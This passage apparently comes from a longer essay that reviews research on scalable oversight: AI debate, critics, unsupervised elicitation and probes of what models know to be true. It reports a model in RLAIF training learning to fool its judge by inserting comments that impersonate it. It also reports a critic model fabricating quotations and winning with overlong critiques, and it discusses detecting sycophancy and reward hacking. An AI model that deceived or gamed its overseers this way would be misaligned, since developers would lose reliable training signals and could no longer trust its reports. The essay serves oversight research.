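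Results for AI judges were mixed. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, although the fall was not statistically significant.

Human judges also have weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), some debaters exploited a bias, such as people's tendency to favor longer arguments. Most judges chose the debater who exploited the bias 63% of the time. The eight judges who decided by looking for inconsistencies chose that debater only twice, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

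*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives the best account so far of when debate helps an AI judge. One model solved a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model that could see the full problem judged it. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings. In those three, it lowered the false positive rate, the measure that rose sharply in the RLHF study, by 7 to 10 points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge stopped checking and just summarized the critic's claims. A single critique gave most of the benefit of the full debate.

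These experiments all test debate after training. The harder problem for RLHF is whether an opponent can stop a model from learning to fool its judge during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is the variant of RLHF in which an AI judge provides the ratings. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge, and did not use the correct answers in the reward.

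Without an opponent, the model soon learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that impersonated it, and the reward kept rising as accuracy fell. When the researchers also trained the model to criticize its own solutions, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the modest difference in peaks, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

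The critic also learned to mislead the judge. It won nearly every exchange by writing long critiques, until the researchers limited them to 150 words. With a weaker judge, it made up quotations from the solution it was criticizing, so an opponent can introduce fabricated evidence as well as expose it. Letting the first model reply improved the weaker judge's verdicts, and verified quotations like those Khan and colleagues used would presumably help too. The remaining errors could be serious, since *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows mathematically that a few wrong verdicts can cause a large error in what a model learns.

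In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), including He's frequent coauthor Shi Feng, question whether the advisers should be opponents. In their alternative to debate, two models look for the source of their disagreement and may change their answers. They tested both methods on hard questions where two different models disagreed and one was right. Weak AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with the new method and 49.2% with debate, which is about the same as guessing between the two answers.

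However, the method does little to strengthen the judge. The two models nearly always reached agreement, and the judge then accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, including those where they had agreed on a wrong answer. Always trusting the more accurate model of each pair would have scored 64.6%. The method also assumes that both models are honest, which is what an overseer may most need to check.

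### When both debaders miss the same flaw

In many of these experiments, including those of Khan, Carro and Kenton and their colleagues, both debaters were copies of one model. The essay study gives a reason to worry about that, although the link is again an inference. Debate rewards a model for revealing a flaw, but the model can do so only if it has learned the relevant fact. In the leap-year example, if one debater never learned the exception, its copy didn't either, so neither can bring up the year 2100.

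A shared false belief could do more harm than shared ignorance. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold. If both copies believe the wrong answer, the one that has to defend the right answer starts at a disadvantage.

Debate between copies of the same model has sometimes succeeded, so this problem doesn't always make debate fail. In the successful debates reported by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, though, a debater could find the decisive evidence in a passage or work it out mathematically. None of these studies measured how debate accuracy changes as the debaters' errors become more alike, and Goel and colleagues list debate among the settings in which they would like to study similarity.

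Choosing a critic from another developer should help somewhat, but less than it once did if capable models are converging on the same mistakes. Before relying on a critic, a developer can test it on questions with known answers. Elasky and colleagues suggest checking whether the critic spots wrong answers better than the judge does, and whether the judge verifies what the critic tells it. Given the results on shared errors, the developer could also count how many of the author's mistakes the critic makes too.

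## Do models represent what is true, and can it be drawn out without human labels?

Debate and weak-to-strong supervision both depend on what models have already learned about truth. Two of He's four papers study this directly. One examines how a model could learn a notion of truth from unlabeled text, and the other tests whether that notion can replace human labels.

### Learning truth from unreliable text

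A language model trained to predict text may avoid repeating a myth even if the myth appears online more often than its correction. The persona hypothesis of Joshi and colleagues could explain why. Sources that tend to be right, such as the BBC and the New York Times, resemble each other in style and in many of their claims, so a model can predict their text better by grouping them together. No source is right about everything, but the group (a "truthful persona") connects true statements about vaccines with true statements about economics.

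If this is correct, a model should start to settle on a persona while it processes the question. The team tested this on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. They gave the questions to Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, and trained a probe on its activations from before it answered. The probe predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score of about 65%, modestly better than guessing. It also beat guessing within five of the six largest topic categories, so it wasn't just detecting topics that Alpaca handles badly.

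In the second test, the team fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions, then tested it on 164 others that were factually unrelated. For example, learning that blood type doesn't affect personality gives a model no information about whether one day's weather reflects the climate.

| Alpaca fine-tuned on | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Separate misconceptions test, human judges |
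|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Ordinary trivia (TriviaQA) | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |

The trivia row shows that practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain. But TruthfulQA has patterns a model can exploit, such as "no" often being the right answer, so the results on a new dataset, in the last column, are important. The rise from 54.2% to 59.4% in that column is well within the margin of error, but the fall to 30.7% is not. The evidence that untruthfulness carries over to a new dataset is therefore stronger than the evidence that truthfulness does.

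These experiments can't show where the persona came from, because the team didn't control Alpaca's training data. So they trained small models from scratch on arithmetic with made-up operators, each of which had a true meaning and a false one. Every equation began with the name of its source. A source that used the true meaning might write 3 op 2 = 5, while one that used the false meaning might write 3 op 2 = 1.

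In one version of the data, two sources were usually right about all four operators and a third source was usually wrong. In the other, each source was right about only two operators, with little overlap. The team also included new sources with equations for three of the operators, and tested the model's answers for them on the fourth. In the first version, where the reliable sources formed a cluster, the model gave true answers for a reliable new source and false ones for an unreliable one. In the second, which had no such cluster, there was no clear pattern. The model even gave false answers for the most reliable new source, because the original source most similar to it was wrong about the fourth operator.

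Probes also found both the true and the false answer in the model's activations, whichever source the equation named. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the model computes both answers and then selects one. That would explain why fine-tuning Alpaca on a fifth of the questions worked as well as fine-tuning it on four fifths, since training would only have to change which answer it selects.

The authors warn that they don't know which features define the cluster. If those features are superficial, such as a formal tone, a well-written falsehood could pass as true. The arithmetic test is also limited as evidence for oversight, because in both versions at least one source in the training data usually used the true meaning of the fourth operator. The model had to work out who would give the true answer, but it never had to find a truth that no source knew. The authors also say the hypothesis implies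 that truthfulness won't extend to areas where the training data contains no true statements. Those areas are likely to include the questions that people can't check.

Anthropic discussed a related idea in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), which treats Claude as something like a character in an AI-generated story. The paper offers a perspective on AI assistants but does not test the 2023 hypothesis.

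### Can a model tell when its own answer is right?

A model may also hold information about whether its own reasoning has worked, which is separate from information about which sources to trust. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), with He He as last author, looked for this information in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, which studied models that write out long chains of reasoning. Such models often reach an answer, write "wait" and try again, so the team trained probes to predict from the activations at each intermediate answer whether that answer was correct.

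Each probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one (0.5 is guessing). For one 8-billion-parameter model, probes scored 0.82 and 0.84 on two sets of math problems, and a probe trained on either set worked almost as well on the other. On logic puzzles, a probe trained on similar puzzles scored only 0.67, and one trained on grade-school math scored 0.56. The probes seem to detect several signals tied to particular kinds of task rather than one general signal of truth.

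Stopping the model once the probe's confidence was high enough still cut the text it generated by about 24%, while accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models encode information about correctness but don't fully use it. The same method was much less effective on a comparable model without training in long reasoning, and a probe barely beat guessing on the misleading programs in the RLHF study. Developers therefore can't assume that the signal will be present.

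A newer approach trains the model to report on itself. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds an "observer" role to a 27-billion-parameter model and trains it to answer questions about the assistant's behavior, using samples of that behavior to determine the correct answers. The observer averaged an AUROC of 0.907 at detecting conduct such as sycophancy and reward hacking. Two larger outside models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that sharing weights with the assistant gives the observer information that isn't in the transcript. This should help most when a model has information that it doesn't report, and least when that information is itself wrong.

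### Labels from the model itself

The probes in the NYU studies needed correct labels to learn from. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the algorithm in the elicitation paper by Wen and colleagues, is meant to work without them. It starts with unlabeled examples, such as math problems with proposed solutions, and searches for the set of true/false labels D with the highest score:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

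To calculate P(D), the mutual predictability, the algorithm hides each label in turn, shows the model all the other labeled examples, and takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It then adds up the results. I(D) counts contradictions under a simple rule, such as that two different answers to the same problem can't both be right. The constant α sets the balance between the two, and the team started with α = 50.

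The paper illustrates the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (automatic checks on code) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Statements 1 and 2 can't both be true, nor can statements 3 and 4. Labeling them false, true, false, true satisfies both constraints, and each label makes the others easier to predict. But true, false, true, false is just as consistent. The first set is chosen only because it fits the meaning of "harmless" that the model learned in pretraining.

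Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gives each label in the first set a probability of 0.9. Then P(D) = 4 × ln 0.9 ≈ −0.42 and U ≈ −21. The reversed set, at 0.7 per label, scores about −71. However, calling all four statements true might score higher than both, because a run of identical labels is easy to continue. At 0.95 per label, the first term is about −10, and subtracting 4 for contradictions (the formula counts each clashing pair twice) gives −14. The penalty alone may therefore be too weak, so ICM also repairs contradictions directly.

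Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another example, favoring unlabeled ones that are logically related to those it has labeled. It can also return to an old example and correct it.
3. It assigns the label that the model considers most probable given all the others.
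4. If two labels now clash, it tries the consistent combinations for that pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
5. It accepts the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, it accepts with probability exp(−d/T), where T shrinks over time, so the search becomes stricter as it goes on.

The team then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on the labels and compared the results with training on other labels:

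| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% (gold) | 81.9% |
| GSM8K, checking math solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% (gold) | 75.1% |
| Alpaca, choosing the better reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (gold) | 77.0% |

Alpaca here is a dataset of paired replies, not the model. People got only 60% right on the gender task, so it tested what happens when a model is better than its supervisors.

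Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on those labels, and then trained the assistant against that reward model. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on math and code. The scores came from a different reward model, so they don't measure how often either assistant was right or whether people would catch its mistakes.

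ICM can only draw out concepts that are already prominent in what the model has learned. To show this, the team invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked for the "better" poem. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. People therefore still have to specify what they want and check that the model has interpreted it as intended. Wen, Ankner and colleagues wrote in a summary of an earlier version, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, that the method gives limited control over the resulting model's behavior.

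### Other things that look like truth

If ICM finds whatever concept is most coherent and salient, that concept may not be truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, had raised this objection to an earlier method, contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS trains a probe on pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". If the probe gives these probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, the method minimizes

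[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one, and the second makes the probe confident. But both terms are also zero for a probe that tracks any yes-or-no property h of the question, such as whether it contains the letter q, with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Such a probe satisfies the formula as well as a probe for truth could.

The same thing happened in practice. When Farquhar and colleagues added "Alice thinks it's positive" or "Alice thinks it's negative" at random to movie reviews, the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers expect later methods to have similar trouble, because a capable model can represent many people's beliefs, and each person's beliefs may be consistent.

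Wen and colleagues reply that mutual predictability deals with this problem. It helps, because a label based on the letter q would be hard for the model to predict from other examples. CCS also did much worse on their benchmarks, with 63.0% on TruthfulQA. But labels that follow Alice's opinion would be easy to predict from one another. The persona hypothesis makes this more worrying, because a model that groups sources by reliability could also represent what an unreliable group would say. This link is an inference, since neither paper tests ICM on such a case.

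Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a theoretical reason why coherence might still track truth. They define coherence as the log of the joint probability of all the answers, computed by conditioning each answer on the ones before it. Debate is an exact instance of maximizing coherence, and ICM is a close variant. They prove that when a model learns from a few labels and many unlabeled questions, preferring coherent answers gives the best worst-case guarantee of its kind if the model's prior expectations best match the process that produces the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the best match available in practice. So if a false belief is common in the training text, the most coherent answers may well include it.

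Tests in 2026 gave worse results for ICM itself. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reran the official code with settings that the original authors confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had labeled 256 examples. On the gender task, it peaked near 65% and fell to 60%. A coauthor of the ICM paper had replicated its main findings with separate code and another model, so they may not be a fluke, but the published algorithm seems fragile. A developer without correct labels also wouldn't know when to stop it before accuracy fell.

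Shrivastava and colleagues found a more basic problem with TruthfulQA. They report that ICM's consistency rule used the gold labels, forcing answers with the same gold label to share a predicted label, although the ICM paper describes the rule as stopping two different answers from both being true. If four wrong answers to a question must share a label, recognizing one as wrong is enough to label the other three correctly. The 90.9% is therefore not a fully unsupervised result. In the ICM paper's own tests, removing the rule made TruthfulQA results only moderately worse, so the leak probably doesn't explain most of the gain.

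Simpler methods gave most of the benefit of gold labels. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53 to 93% of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many gold-labeled ones. Reusing the model's predictions as examples in the next round, while enforcing consistency, closed 83 to 100%. Matching gold labels on these benchmarks is evidently not very hard. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, gold labels added about 10 points, while the simple methods mostly stalled or collapsed. The critics didn't run ICM at that size.

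Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, then tried conditions closer to real use. Fabien Roger of Anthropic co-wrote this study, the previous one and the ICM paper. ICM was too expensive to include, so the team used the cheaper method of reusing predictions, along with CCS and other probes. No method was reliable:

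- Adding a professor's opinion in favor of a randomly chosen math solution cost most methods more than 10 points of accuracy.
- When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.
- On a mix of math and political value judgments, the methods were about as confident on the value judgments, which have no correct answer.

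The professor plays the same role as Alice, in a more realistic setting. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, because people use these methods when they have no correct answers to check against.

### Learn from weak labels or discard them?

Wen and colleagues describe unsupervised elicitation as a special case of weak-to-strong supervision in which the developer ignores the weak labels. This worked well on the gender task, where the human training labels were only 53.8% accurate and prompting with them left much of the model's ability unused. But a Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 production-grade human labels was more accurate on average than its ICM counterpart. When trained on only 512 human labels, the reward model was about 6% worse than an ICM model trained on 5,000 unlabeled pairs.

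The kind of error in the labels matters as well as the number. Wen and colleagues also prompted Llama models with many examples whose labels were as accurate as ICM's but had random mistakes, and the results were substantially worse than with ICM's labels. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding better. Human mistakes aren't random, since reviewers tend to miss the same things. Alpaca's truthfulness fell so far after training on false answers that consistent human errors might not average out, and might instead teach a stronger model to imitate people who hold those misconceptions. The persona experiments didn't test a weak supervisor, so this is a conjecture, but it fits the finding by Goel and colleagues that strong models gain more from supervisors whose mistakes differ from their own.

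A third option is to use reliable labels from an easier task. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to detect malicious computer commands. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, while no unsupervised method got above 0.75 when at least 99% of its training examples were safe. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe reached only 0.67. Combining easy labels with unsupervised training sometimes helped but didn't solve the problem. Canavan and colleagues didn't test weak-to-strong methods, but they note that these reward confident predictions in a similar way, so they may be just as likely to learn the professor's opinion.
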